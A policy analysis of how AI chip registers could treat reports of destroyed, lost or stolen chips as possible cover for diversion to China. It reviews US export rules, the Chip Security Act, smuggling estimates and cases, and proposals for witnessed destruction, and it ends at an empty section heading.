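# Tracking destroyed, lost and stolen AI chips: when registers should trigger an investigation of possible diversion

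## What is an AI chip register, and why do missing chips matter to it?

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running large AI models. Most AI chips descend from the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed to draw images on screens. Researchers began using GPUs to train neural networks around 2010. The American company Nvidia makes the best-known AI chips, including the H100, from 2022. Analysts add up the computing capacity of different kinds of chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100. Data centers house the chips in servers, which commonly hold eight each.

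A single AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that traces illicit trade, found Chinese universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, according to press reports quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That is about $34,000 per GPU, including the surrounding equipment. A leading AI developer needs thousands or even tens of thousands of chips, according to Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank.

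Governments care who holds these chips because, of all the inputs to AI development, chips are the easiest to count. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that people can easily share data, algorithms and trained models, whereas chips are physical objects from a supply chain that a few companies dominate. Large AI projects also need thousands of chips, usually in one place with a large power supply. A government that knows who holds the biggest stocks therefore has a rough idea of who could build the most capable systems. Some researchers would also require anyone who uses large numbers of chips to prove that the resulting models meet safety standards. Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI* treats a registry of chip owners as necessary for such a regime.

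In October 2022 the United States barred exports to China of chips that roughly match or exceed Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, in computing performance and in the speed at which they exchange data with other chips (Grunewald and Aird, 2023, *AI chip smuggling into China*). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers and enforces the controls and has revised them several times. Its latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule restores licence requirements for a long list of countries that includes China. It adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. It also requires a licence for chips in data centers that provide significant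 computing power to Chinese companies. BIS (2026) said this last requirement was meant to stop customers from getting round the shipping limits by renting chips in third countries.

The lawfulness of a chip's use can depend on where it goes after the first sale and on who uses it there. Diversion is the movement of a chip to a user, place or use that the rules forbid or that nobody declared. A register of AI chips is a database of individual chips, their identifiers, their owners and, in some designs, their locations. Inspectors can detect possible diversion by comparing the chips they find with those listed in the register. An inspector who finds 800 chips in a building where the register lists 1,000 can ask about the missing 200. Without a register, the inspector would not know that any were missing. According to Fist and Grunewald, the main weakness of US enforcement in 2023 was that BIS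 had no reliable way of knowing where the chips ought to be.

### How a chip's record ends

Adam Jones's blog post *OHGOOD* (2024) gives the fullest description of how a register would work day to day. It proposes that an international non-profit, the Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database, keep the register. In Jones's design, the manufacturer opens a record when it makes a chip and gives the chip an identifier that is hard to remove or forge. After each sale, the registration moves to the new owner within a set period, such as seven days. Cloud companies also report who rents their chips.

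After that, the record can close in a few ways. The chip may pass to a buyer who poses so little risk that tracking stops. Jones would base that decision on the type of chip, the quantity and what the seller knows about the buyer. The chip may also become too old to need tracking, or the owner may file a loss report, a notice that the chip has been destroyed, damaged beyond use, lost or stolen.

A false report of any of these endings hides a chip at least as well as a false sale does. Suppose a company holds 1,000 chips and wants to send them to a forbidden customer. If it invents a sale, it has to name a buyer. Jones would require that buyer to confirm the transfer, prove its identity and declare who really controls it. The company therefore needs an accomplice, which then has to answer for 1,000 chips it does not have. If the company instead claims that it sold the chips to low-risk customers,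 which ends tracking, Jones would still keep the order numbers on file and audit the seller when the quantities are large. But a report that the chips burned in a warehouse fire names no other party, and once the register accepts it, nobody has to show the chips again.

Jones points out that a buyer can prove possession of a chip if the chip carries a secret key and can sign a message with it, while a seller has no comparable way to prove that it no longer has the chip. The same asymmetry seems to apply to loss. A signature can prove that a chip still exists, but the lack of one doesn't prove that the chip was destroyed, because it may just be switched off.

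### Where the idea comes from

Two proposals for a US registry appeared in October 2023. On 4 October, Grunewald and Aird, then at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommended with "high confidence" that BIS set up a registry of the current owners of controlled chips outside the United States. They expected it to support random inspections and show the government where large numbers of chips were accumulating. They also thought it could help exporters by reducing uncertainty about the rules and improving their access to foreign markets.

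Fist and Grunewald followed on 24 October with a working plan. BIS would collect the data by attaching a reporting duty to export licences that it would normally grant. Owners would then report any chip that they resold or that was destroyed or lost. Every two weeks, BIS would choose chips at random from the registry and give their owners short notice to produce them, perhaps by mailing them to a US government office. A sampling formula would set the number of inspections. If an owner failed to produce a chip, or if the chip showed tampering, BIS could investigate that owner and any previous owner, check the owner's premises, or issue a temporary order denying further purchases.

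Those consequences apply to chips that an owner should have but cannot produce. But an owner who has already reported a chip lost has given a reason for its absence before anyone asks. The plan therefore depends on loss reports being true, although it covers them only briefly.

In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues extended the idea to an international registry, a ledger of chip transfers that officials could audit to detect diversion and assign liability for it. They presented the registry as an option to explore, and wanted to first resolve questions about privacy, misuse by oppressive governments, and whether small buyers could be exempted.

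Jones's post of May 2024, which credits earlier work on verifying AI rules and treaties, takes up the question of what to do with the loss reports themselves. For large numbers of chips, Jones writes, a report "might warrant an in-depth investigation" to make sure that nobody has diverted them to dangerous uses. Jones expects few reports of that size, for reasons that come in three steps:

1. A chip powerful enough to be worth tracking will usually be highly valuable.
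2. Owners of valuable chips have an incentive to handle them securely, so large batches should seldom go missing.
3. An organisation that replaces a large stock with newer chips will probably sell the old ones, so large batches should seldom be scrapped either.

Jones allows for a few exceptions to the third step, mainly very security-conscious owners such as intelligence agencies. British standards for sensitive information require any digital memory to be physically destroyed, by shredding, smelting or similar means, and this includes the memory built into AI chips.

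If the reasoning holds, large loss reports would be rare enough for whoever runs the register to investigate each one, and any such report would already be mildly suspicious. But Jones gives no figure for how many chips count as a large number or how many losses to expect, and the second and third steps of the reasoning both depend on an untested claim about how resale value affects owners.

Jones also suggests in the post that manufacturers pay a refundable deposit on each new chip, say 5 percent of its cost, which later owners would get back in instalments over five years. An unclaimed instalment would prompt the authorities to look into the last known holder. This would help when a chip goes missing and nobody reports it. It would help less when the owner has reported the chip destroyed, since the report would explain why nobody is claiming the money.

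### How much smuggling there is, and by what routes

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers moved chips with the computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, which would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power and about 3 percent of the world's.

Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways. Its researchers first added up the publicly alleged cases, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then lowered the total for allegations that may be false or overstated and raised it for undetected cases. Separately, they multiplied the likely number of Chinese black-market vendors by the volume each seems to sell. The first method gives a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000, and the published estimate combines the two. The biggest unknown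 is the share of diversion that is detected. Epoch AI puts it at around a quarter but allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, so the estimate's range deserves more attention than its median.

Other estimates overlap with this one. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone, and Epoch AI's median for that year is 169,000. Grunewald and Aird's 2023 forecasts look low by comparison. They thought a determined effort, with no new countermeasures, might bring 5,500 chips into China in 2025, with an upper bound of 200,000, while Epoch AI's median for that year is 280,000.

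If Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents to date is 3 percent of the world's stock, that stock was about 22 million at the end of 2025. False loss reports covering 1 percent of it would conceal about 220,000 H100-equivalents, a third of the smuggling estimate.

Grunewald and Aird predicted smugglers' methods more accurately than the numbers involved. They expected smugglers either to set up many shell companies that place small orders with distributors, or to use real cloud companies as fronts that order in bulk. Most cases since then resemble one of these methods. Two of them, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about 90% of the capacity in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions.

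US prosecutors accuse people connected with the server maker Super Micro Computer, including its co-founder Wally Liaw, of steering $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed many of them on to China. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the company is not a defendant. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the company's compliance team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025, but prosecutors say the inspectors were looking at dummies and the real machines were already gone. It also reports that in December, on the eve of a Commerce Department inspection, a recording captured the broker Willy Sun and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers. Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts.

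On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a third defendant, Shuwei Shao, and alleged that the group had diverted servers for Megaspeed and its customers, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that Shao allegedly used his own companies to conceal who the orders were for. Epoch AI had counted Super Micro and Megaspeed as separate cases, so its total of allegedly diverted chips may count some twice.

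The smaller cases are similar. In a Florida case, the buyer was a supposed real-estate firm with no completed deals. In Houston, prosecutors allege that a warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with a nonexistent brand's. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes three people arrested in March 2026 over false certificates that 750 servers, worth about $170 million, were not bound for China. C4ADS found Chinese universities buying through uncredentialed companies. It also found 50 shipments that reached Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia.

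People have foreseen that chips could be diverted under a false report of loss, theft or destruction, but none of the cases that Epoch AI, C4ADS and EconoTimes have described so far involves such a report. The Megaspeed case comes closest, because chips do seem to be missing. Nvidia catalogued servers equivalent to about 86,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 or more GPUs, which leaves some 50,000 unaccounted for. But the published accounts don't suggest that Megaspeed reported them lost, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of them went to China.

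It is unclear how reassuring that is, because the record covers only schemes that came to light, and a false loss report that worked would not be in it. The published accounts also don't mention any register of chips, and without one there is little to gain from falsely reporting a chip as lost. The Super Micro defendants allegedly needed dummy servers because inspectors expected to see servers. A register that checked each chip's key would make dummies and swapped stickers much less useful, so an owner who needed to account for diverted chips would have more reason to say they had been stolen or shredded.

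## What must owners report today when chips are lost, stolen or scrapped?

As of December 2026, US export rules don't seem to have a general requirement that owners of AI chips tell the government when a chip burns, breaks, disappears or goes to a recycler. BIS mostly collects information when companies ship chips or apply for permission to ship them, and it learns what happens to the chips in later years only in special cases. Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which could change this for chips outside the United States.

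### Export records and licences

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, require companies to keep contracts, invoices, shipping papers and similar records of their exports for five years and to produce them if BIS asks. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that the provision listing these records, 15 CFR 762.2(a), leaves out inventory logs. BIS also has licence applications and the electronic filings that exporters make before shipment. These show how many chips went to a customer in total, but not how many the customer still has.

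Suppose the filings show that a data center in Thailand received 2,000 chips over three years, but inspectors find only 1,850. The owner says the other 150 failed and went to a recycler. That may be true, but the record-keeping provision did not require the owner to keep a log that could support or contradict this.

Another part of the regulations, 15 CFR 764.2(g), comes closer to a general duty. It requires anyone who has made a statement to BIS to notify the agency immediately, in writing, when a material fact changes. If a company obtained a licence by stating that 1,000 chips would stay in a named building, and thieves then take them, the company may well have to tell BIS. But the clause doesn't mention loss, theft or destruction, and it is less clear that scrapping a few dozen broken chips would count as a material change. The clause also binds whoever made the statement, which after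 a resale may be an exporter who doesn't know what the current owner has lost.

Some owners may have stricter duties that outsiders can't see, because BIS can attach conditions to individual licences and US law keeps licence details confidential. A licence could already require its holder to report losses. Fist and Grunewald's registry plan would also have relied on licence conditions.

At least one related BIS rule sets a deadline for resolving unexplained problems. In December 2024, BIS created an exception that lets some companies ship certain types of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory mounted beside the processor in an AI chip, directly to packaging plants without a licence. According to a summary by the law firm Covington, *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), companies that use the exception must report certain warning signs that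 they haven't resolved within 60 days. There doesn't seem to be an equivalent deadline for finished chips that go missing from a data center.

### Data centers with advance approval

The strongest inventory duty applies to participants in a voluntary programme. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has long allowed certain foreign buyers, called Validated End Users, to receive controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened the programme to data centres in specified countries, to make exports of advanced chips and other equipment to them quicker and more reliable. According to Avellar and Grunewald, approved operators must in return keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year.

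Such reports can reveal a loss indirectly. If an operator lists 10,000 chips in June and 9,900 in December, and has bought none in between, BIS can see that 100 have gone and ask why. But Avellar and Grunewald's description of the duty doesn't mention loss, theft or destruction, or any obligation to explain a fall in numbers. Detecting losses this way would also be slow. Thieves who struck the day after a report would have almost six months before the next one was due, ample time to ship the chips abroad and install them.

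Totals can also hide losses, because an operator that lost 100 chips and bought 100 new ones would report the same number as before. The log would need to list individual chips to be much use as a register. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could require inventory records from other owners too.

### H200 sales to China and the November 2026 rule

On 13 January 2026 the Trump administration began to consider licences case by case for exporting Nvidia's H200 and chips with similar performance to China. The H200 is a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that up to 900,000 H200-equivalents could go to China under the policy, a limit that would rise with any further US sales.

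According to the memo, exporters must certify that they are selling China less than half as many chips of a given model as they have sold for use in the United States, and that the exports won't delay American orders. A laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave. The Chinese recipient must provide plans for vetting its customers and for physically securing the chips, and exporters must list the proposed remote users in countries of concern.

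None of the memo's conditions requires anyone to report chips that are later lost, stolen or scrapped. A security plan could include a promise to report them, but IAPS argues that BIS would have "almost zero leverage" to enforce a plan once the chips were in China, partly because a buyer that had already obtained hundreds of thousands of H200s might not need any more. Chips exported under this policy are in China lawfully, so the worry is that they might go to a forbidden user there, such as the military. The owner could then explain their absence from the approved site by reporting them lost.

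The rule of 19 November 2026 also requires some reporting. It exempts US-headquartered buyers in Malaysia, Singapore and the three other newly restricted countries only "provided certain reporting requirements are met", according to *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Morrison Foerster says the reports come from the exporter, or from whoever later re-exports or transfers the chips, so the duty seems to concern deliveries. Neither BIS's summary of the rule nor the law firm's mentions losses after the chips arrive.

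Even so, the rule shows that BIS is willing to put duties on later holders. Morrison Foerster notes that the licence requirement for data centers serving Chinese companies applies even to holders who had no part in the original sale of the chips. BIS could presumably also require whoever holds the chips to report their loss.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Negotiators then added it to the annual defense bill, whose text was released on 8 December. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the bill still needed a final vote in both chambers. Bloomberg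 expected Congress to pass the new controls within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

The act would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism", a way to check that nobody has diverted them to China or another country under a US arms embargo. Its reporting duty has weakened over time. The Senate bill, as introduced, required licence holders to "promptly report" credible information that a chip was somewhere other than its stated location, had gone to a different user, or had been tampered with. An exporter who learned of a theft would usually have had to report it, because a stolen chip is no longer at its stated location, but would probably not have had to report chips destroyed in a warehouse fire.

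Huizenga's August 2025 text, published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), kept the reporting duty. On the eve of the committee's vote in March 2026, the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) still described reporting as mandatory. By June, the duty had become optional for the Commerce Department to impose. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered to the defense bill, gives the department a year to issue a final rule that "may include a reporting requirement". Negotiators may have changed the wording again before December.

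The optional duty in the June text is broader than the mandatory one it replaced. Companies would have to inform BIS whenever a security mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. They would have to do so even without evidence of wrongdoing. If the mechanism relied on a signal from the chip, a chip destroyed in a fire would stop sending it, and the missing signal alone could lead to a report.

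It would also lead to many reports about chips that are safe. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once and that some data centers have no outside internet connection. The usefulness of the reports would depend heavily on what the Commerce Department accepted as a reasonable time.

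The June text also lets the department choose other mechanisms and vary them by region and company. One is a periodic audit or inventory at the approved site. Laiba Rehman, a blogger without legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that "periodic" need not mean random or at short notice, so owners could prepare for a visit.

Alternatively, a US-headquartered company, or another company that the department considers reliable, can periodically state that all its chips "are accounted for". A US company using this option must certify that it keeps secure control of the chips' operation, repair and disposal. But the June text doesn't define "accounted for", and it mentions disposal but not loss, theft or destruction. A company might reasonably consider a chip accounted for if it knows that a contractor shredded it, or even if it has a police report of the theft.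 Unless the department fills this gap, a company could write off missing chips and still state that all its chips are accounted for.

The most important clause for a register may be one on enforcement, under which the Commerce Department may keep a record of exported chips, including the location and current end user of each. The department could require anyone involved in making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips to supply this information. That would be enough for a register much like the one Fist and Grunewald proposed, and the department could presumably ask for loss reports to keep it accurate. But the clause doesn't require the department to use these powers.

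The act also doesn't direct the department to apply any of its requirements to chips inside the United States, so it wouldn't cover a reported theft from a Texas warehouse, even if the chips later turned up in Shenzhen. The department may waive the requirements if it finds that they unduly burden US competitiveness and conflict with national security, and that its existing export-control powers haven't done enough about competing foreign chips.

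In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could implement them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). If the act becomes law in December 2026 with the June timetable, the final rule will be due around the end of 2027.

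### Rules in other countries

Malaysia has tightened its controls because smugglers have used it as a route to China. In an October 2025 letter to the US Commerce Secretary, Cotton (2025) credited Malaysian officials with beginning to crack down, and cited press coverage of their decision to require permits for trade in high-end American AI chips. Through permits, the government learns about chips that owners openly move across the border, but permits alone would not reveal a theft from a Malaysian data center or a false report of one.

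Export controls in Singapore, Taiwan and the European Union also centre on the movement of goods, and it is unclear whether any of their licences require owners to report losses. EU waste law requires member states to track discarded electronics by weight, so the statistics don't show which chips were in scrapped servers.

### What owners tell insurers, lenders and manufacturers

Owners often have commercial reasons to report a loss even when the law doesn't require it. A standard American commercial property policy requires the policyholder to notify the insurer promptly, and to notify the police if someone may have broken the law. The insurer can also demand a sworn statement of the loss within 60 days of the request. American businesses generally have no legal duty to tell the police about a theft from their own premises, so insurance may be the main reason they do. Many large companies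 insure themselves up to some amount, and they may not have to tell anyone outside the company about losses below it.

Some cloud companies borrow against their AI chips. These loan agreements usually require the borrower to insure the chips and to tell the lender about serious damage or loss, because the lender could otherwise hold a claim on chips that no longer exist. The contract determines which damage or losses are serious enough to report, and a lender with a claim on 20,000 chips may not care about losing 50.

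Manufacturers hear mostly about failures. An owner making a warranty claim normally gives the serial number and returns the faulty part, so the manufacturer or server vendor may receive the chip itself, which is better evidence than the owner's word. But owners have little reason to tell the manufacturer about a theft, which an ordinary warranty doesn't cover, or about a failure after the warranty expires.

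None of these reports normally goes to BIS, but a seller might still have to act on one. Avellar and Grunewald explain that BIS guidance requires exporters to look into warning signs and forbids them from deliberately avoiding inconvenient facts. A customer's report of a large theft, followed immediately by an order for replacements, could well be such a sign.

### Who must tell whom

| Rule or arrangement | Who reports to whom | What they report | How fast | Gap |
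|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export records | Companies in the transaction, to BIS on request | Shipments and related papers | When BIS asks | No inventory logs |
| Duty to correct statements to BIS | Whoever made the statement, to BIS | Changes in material facts | Immediately | Doesn't name loss, theft or destruction |
| Data Center Validated End Users | Approved operators, to BIS | Inventory | Twice a year | No clear duty to explain missing chips |
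| H200 sales to China | Exporters, to BIS, with plans from recipients | Sales limits, customers and security plans | Before export | No known loss-reporting condition |
| November 2026 exemption for US-headquartered buyers | Exporters and later transferors, to BIS | Apparently deliveries | Unclear | No known duty to report later losses |
| Chip Security Act, June 2026 text (not yet law) | Companies chosen by the Commerce Department, to BIS | Unconfirmed chips and tampering | After a reasonable time | Optional; leaves out chips in the US |
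| Malaysian trade permits | Traders, to the Malaysian government | Cross-border trade | Before shipment | Loss duties unclear, as in Singapore, Taiwan and the EU |
| Property insurance | Policyholders, to insurers and police | Insured losses and thefts | Promptly | BIS not told; self-insured losses missing |
| Secured loans | Borrowers, to lenders | Serious loss of collateral | Set by contract | BIS not told; small losses may not count |
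| Warranties | Owners, to manufacturers or vendors | Failed parts | Before the warranty expires | BIS not told; theft not covered |

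## How should a register record a chip that is gone?

If the Commerce Department or an international body asked owners to report missing chips, it would have to decide what a report should contain and what evidence would close the entry. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) contains the fullest draft for US law, a rule that BIS could adopt. Owners would send BIS a spreadsheet whenever more than 100 controlled items changed location or owner within three months, if the changes involved a foreign place or company. For each item, they would list the serial number, product, new owner, operator of the new location, dates of the move, and whether anyone has declared the item lost.

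That last field is the draft's only provision for loss, and it isn't clear what would lead an owner to fill it in. A chip that burns in its rack doesn't change location or owner. A theft might count as a change of location, but an owner who lost 80 chips in a quarter could stay under the limit and not report them. Owners would also have until the end of the following month to report, so BIS might not learn of a theft on 1 March until 30 April.

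The single "lost" status also merges cases that leave different evidence. Someone other than the owner can examine the fragments of a shredded chip or the whole of a broken one. When a chip is lost or stolen, an outsider can only check the owner's account. The registrar (whoever runs the register) could therefore close the entry for a destroyed chip but should probably keep the entry for a missing one open.

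### Four kinds of loss

A chip is destroyed when it can never work again, whether a contractor shredded it or a warehouse fire melted it. If the owner plans the destruction, someone else can check the chip's identity. They have to do this before the chip is shredded, because nobody can tell afterwards which chip the fragments came from. The evidence would be a destruction certificate, signed within a few days by someone who neither owns the chip nor gains from its disappearance.

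Because a fire gives no such warning, the owner should report it within two or three days, before anyone clears the site, so that a fire investigator or the insurer's loss adjuster can count the remains. If heat has made the serial numbers unreadable, the investigator might be able to confirm that about 400 chips burned but not which ones, and the record should show that the evidence is weaker. If a chip listed as destroyed later turns up in working order, the registrar should reopen its entry and review whatever else the same person certified.

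The owner can hand over a chip that is damaged beyond use, but proving that the damage is permanent is harder, since a working chip with a bad connector also fails to start. The manufacturer or an independent repairer can test it. These failures are not urgent while the chip is in a locked store, so owners could report them monthly, as long as they did so before the chip left the site. The entry should be easy to reverse, because repairers will get some of these chips working again, and an owner who expects an investigation each time may stop reporting faults.

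Some chips are lost, meaning that the owner can't find them and doesn't know why. The owner can produce stock records, door logs and the date when the chip last passed an identity check. An auditor can confirm that these agree and that the owner searched, but not that the chip is really gone. If owners had to give a first notice within a week and then had 30 days to search, they would have time to find mislabelled boxes. If the chip reappears and passes an identity check, the registrar can restore its entry but should keep the gap on record, because a chip that was missing for eight months may have been running in someone else's data center.

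Theft often leaves better evidence, such as camera footage or cut locks. A police report can consist entirely of what the owner told the police, so the findings of a police inquiry, or of an insurer that investigated before paying, are worth more. Speed also matters more here than in the other cases. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that lost or stolen chips would be hard to find, because from a distance they look like any other computer hardware. A one-day deadline for reporting a theft would give customs officers some chance of intercepting the chips. Carriers would need to meet the same deadline, since they may discover a theft in transit before the owner does. If the police recover a chip, someone should check it for tampering before it returns to service.

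None of the published proposals sets separate deadlines for these cases. The exact deadlines matter less than keeping the cases separate, because if one vague category covers everything, owners will presumably choose it whenever the evidence is poor.

### One failed chip, from the rack to the shredder

Most entries will probably concern ordinary breakdowns. Suppose that on 3 March 2027 a chip in a Malaysian data center starts producing memory errors. The table shows what its record might contain two days later. The fields for the product, the owner and the location follow the CNAS draft, and most of the others are additions a register would need to handle losses.

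| Field | Example entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | The chip's public key; serial numbers of the board and the server | Connects the chip's electronic identity with marks that people can still read after it fails |
| Product | H100; 1 H100-equivalent | Allows officials to add up losses of different chips |
| Owner | A cloud company in Kuala Lumpur | Shows who must report |
| Current holder and address | The data center's locked store, Johor | Shows who must produce the chip |
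| Status | Failed, awaiting return to the maker | Separates breakdown from destruction, loss and theft |
| Last proof of identity | Signed message, 3 March 2027 | Limits the period in which someone could have swapped the chip |
| Dates | Fault on 3 March; report on 5 March | Shows late reporting |
| Incident number | 2027-0418, one chip | Groups chips that left service in the same event |
| Evidence | Error log; photographs of the board | Gives an investigator somewhere to start |
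| Confirmed by | Nobody yet | Separates the owner's word from a check |
| Replacement | None yet | Stops the new chip from hiding the old one |
| Earlier entries | In service since 12 June 2026 | Preserves the history when the status changes |

The public key in the first row is paired with the secret key inside the chip. The registrar can use the public key to check the chip's signature without knowing the secret key. This kind of proof is called attestation. In the example, the chip still responds to simple commands despite its memory errors, so the technician has it sign a message before removing it, since this may be the last chance to confirm which chip it is.

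The chip is still under warranty, so the data center sends it back to the maker. Proposals differ widely on what should happen next. The draft treaty described below would require 14 days' notice and official approval before the chip could move. The CNAS rule would usually not apply, because the move involves only one chip. It would be less burdensome for the data center to record the shipment when it leaves and for the repair center to scan the chip when it arrives. The register could then flag any shipment that took more than, say, ten days.

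The data center should remain answerable for the chip until that scan. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar chain of custody that would follow chips from the factory to their destruction. If someone diverts a chip, the responsibility falls on its latest recorded holder. The data center would then have good reason to check that the repair center had received a chip rather than an empty box.

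The maker sends a replacement, which needs its own record. If the vendor replaced a whole board of eight chips, seven working chips would also leave the building, and all eight records would have to change.

Engineers at the repair center may fix the chip, in which case it signs a new message and returns to service, quite possibly with a different customer. If it is beyond repair, they may keep it for a few months to study the fault, then pass it to a recycler. The registrar should close the record only after the recycler has destroyed the chip and someone has certified its destruction. By then the data center that first reported the fault may not know where the chip is, so the duty to obtain the certificate has to pass to each new holder along with the chip.

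### The strictest published rule

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans large training runs. Members would have to keep any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared facility. Each member country would give the coalition's technical body a register of these chips' locations, types and any unique identifiers, and update it at least every 90 days.

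*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that broken, defective and surplus chips "continue to be treated as functional chips" until the technical body has arranged certification of their destruction (draft Article V, paragraph 7). Anyone destroying a chip would have to do so under oversight, use an approved method and submit a certificate. Nobody could salvage or resell the parts without express permission.

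This removes much of the advantage of a false report. An owner of 10,000 chips who says that 300 have broken still has 10,000 chips on the register, and inspectors can still ask to see all of them. The owner can reduce the total only by handing over 300 chips to be destroyed in front of a witness.

The paragraph in the draft agreement doesn't mention lost or stolen chips. Read strictly, it seems to keep a stolen chip on its country's register indefinitely, since nobody can certify the destruction of a missing chip. That may be sensible, because it would give the country a reason to keep looking. But the register would slowly fill with chips that nobody expected to recover, and inspectors would need these listed separately to make sense of the totals. The draft also leaves the approved methods of destruction to an annex that hasn't been written, and it acknowledges that the political will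 for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

Mauricio Baker had considered the same problem two years earlier in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Baker describes a system in which data-center chips are allowed only in factories, data centers, storage sites and "elimination facilities" that destroy old chips, or in transit between them for a limited time. One way to cheat would be to report falsely that a facility had melted the chips. Baker suggests that inspectors could watch the destruction and that surveillance equipment could record it when they were away. Baker uses the system to show that reliable checks are possible, and says explicitly that it is not a policy suggestion.

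Baker's alternative is to make owners store old chips until the chips are unusable or obsolete. If an owner then diverts them instead of destroying them, little harm follows. Baker lists this waiting period among measures that together seem capable of detecting at least 90 percent of attempts to move chips to secret sites.

It is unclear how long the period would have to be, and Baker doesn't give a number. US officials were still rationing exports of the H200 to China in 2026, although its processor dates from 2022, so four years would probably be too short. Fist and Grunewald wrote in a 2023 paper for CNAS that chips' performance per dollar doubles roughly every two years. On that trend, a chip stored for eight years would offer about a sixteenth of the performance that its original price could buy in new chips.

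Storage also requires inspectors to check that the chips stay in the warehouse. Baker proposes that they choose identifiers at random, ask to see the matching chips, and confirm that the warehouse is not secretly a data center. A warehouse full of retired chips that still work might attract thieves. Owners with sensitive data would also object, since some have to destroy anything containing memory and would not want to wait eight years to do so.

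### What supervision would cost

The main attraction of self-reporting is that it costs almost nothing. Supervision also seems affordable, at least for chips this expensive. Fist and Grunewald estimated that mailing a chip to a US government office on the same continent would cost about $50, and the staff time to inspect it another $50. They added about $10 million a year for staff and equipment at 30 offices, which could together handle 30,000 chips.

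The offices proposed for random inspections of working chips could also receive dead ones. At full capacity, they would cost about $13 million a year, or $430 per chip, which is less than 1.5 percent of the roughly $30,000 price of a restricted chip. Shredding the chips afterwards would probably add little to the cost.

In 2023, Baker made a rougher comparison between a whole inspection system for AI chips and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out about 2,900 inspections a year. Baker expected the direct costs of inspecting AI chips to be lower than those of nuclear inspections, or at most ten times as high. At the time, Fist and Grunewald thought that about a million controlled chips had been exported, and the stock has grown enormously since. The number of dead chips to supervise would depend on how often chips fail, and published failure rates vary widely.

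Supervising destruction would probably cost least where failed chips already collect. Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 percent of the market for high-end AI chips in 2024, according to Convergence Analysis' *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*. Many chips that fail under warranty go back to these companies or to the firms that build servers for them. An inspector could witness the destruction of hundreds of chips in a day at a large repair center, but might see only three on a visit to a small owner.

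A register could therefore require a witnessed certificate for every chip that passes through a repair center or an approved recycler, and tell small owners to send their dead chips to one of these. Intelligence agencies would need other arrangements, perhaps a witness with security clearance from a different part of the government. Owners would then self-report destruction without a witness mostly after fires and similar accidents. This is weaker than MIRI's rule, because the register would still rely partly on the owner's account of an accident, but it would not need a treaty.

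### Why identity is the weak point

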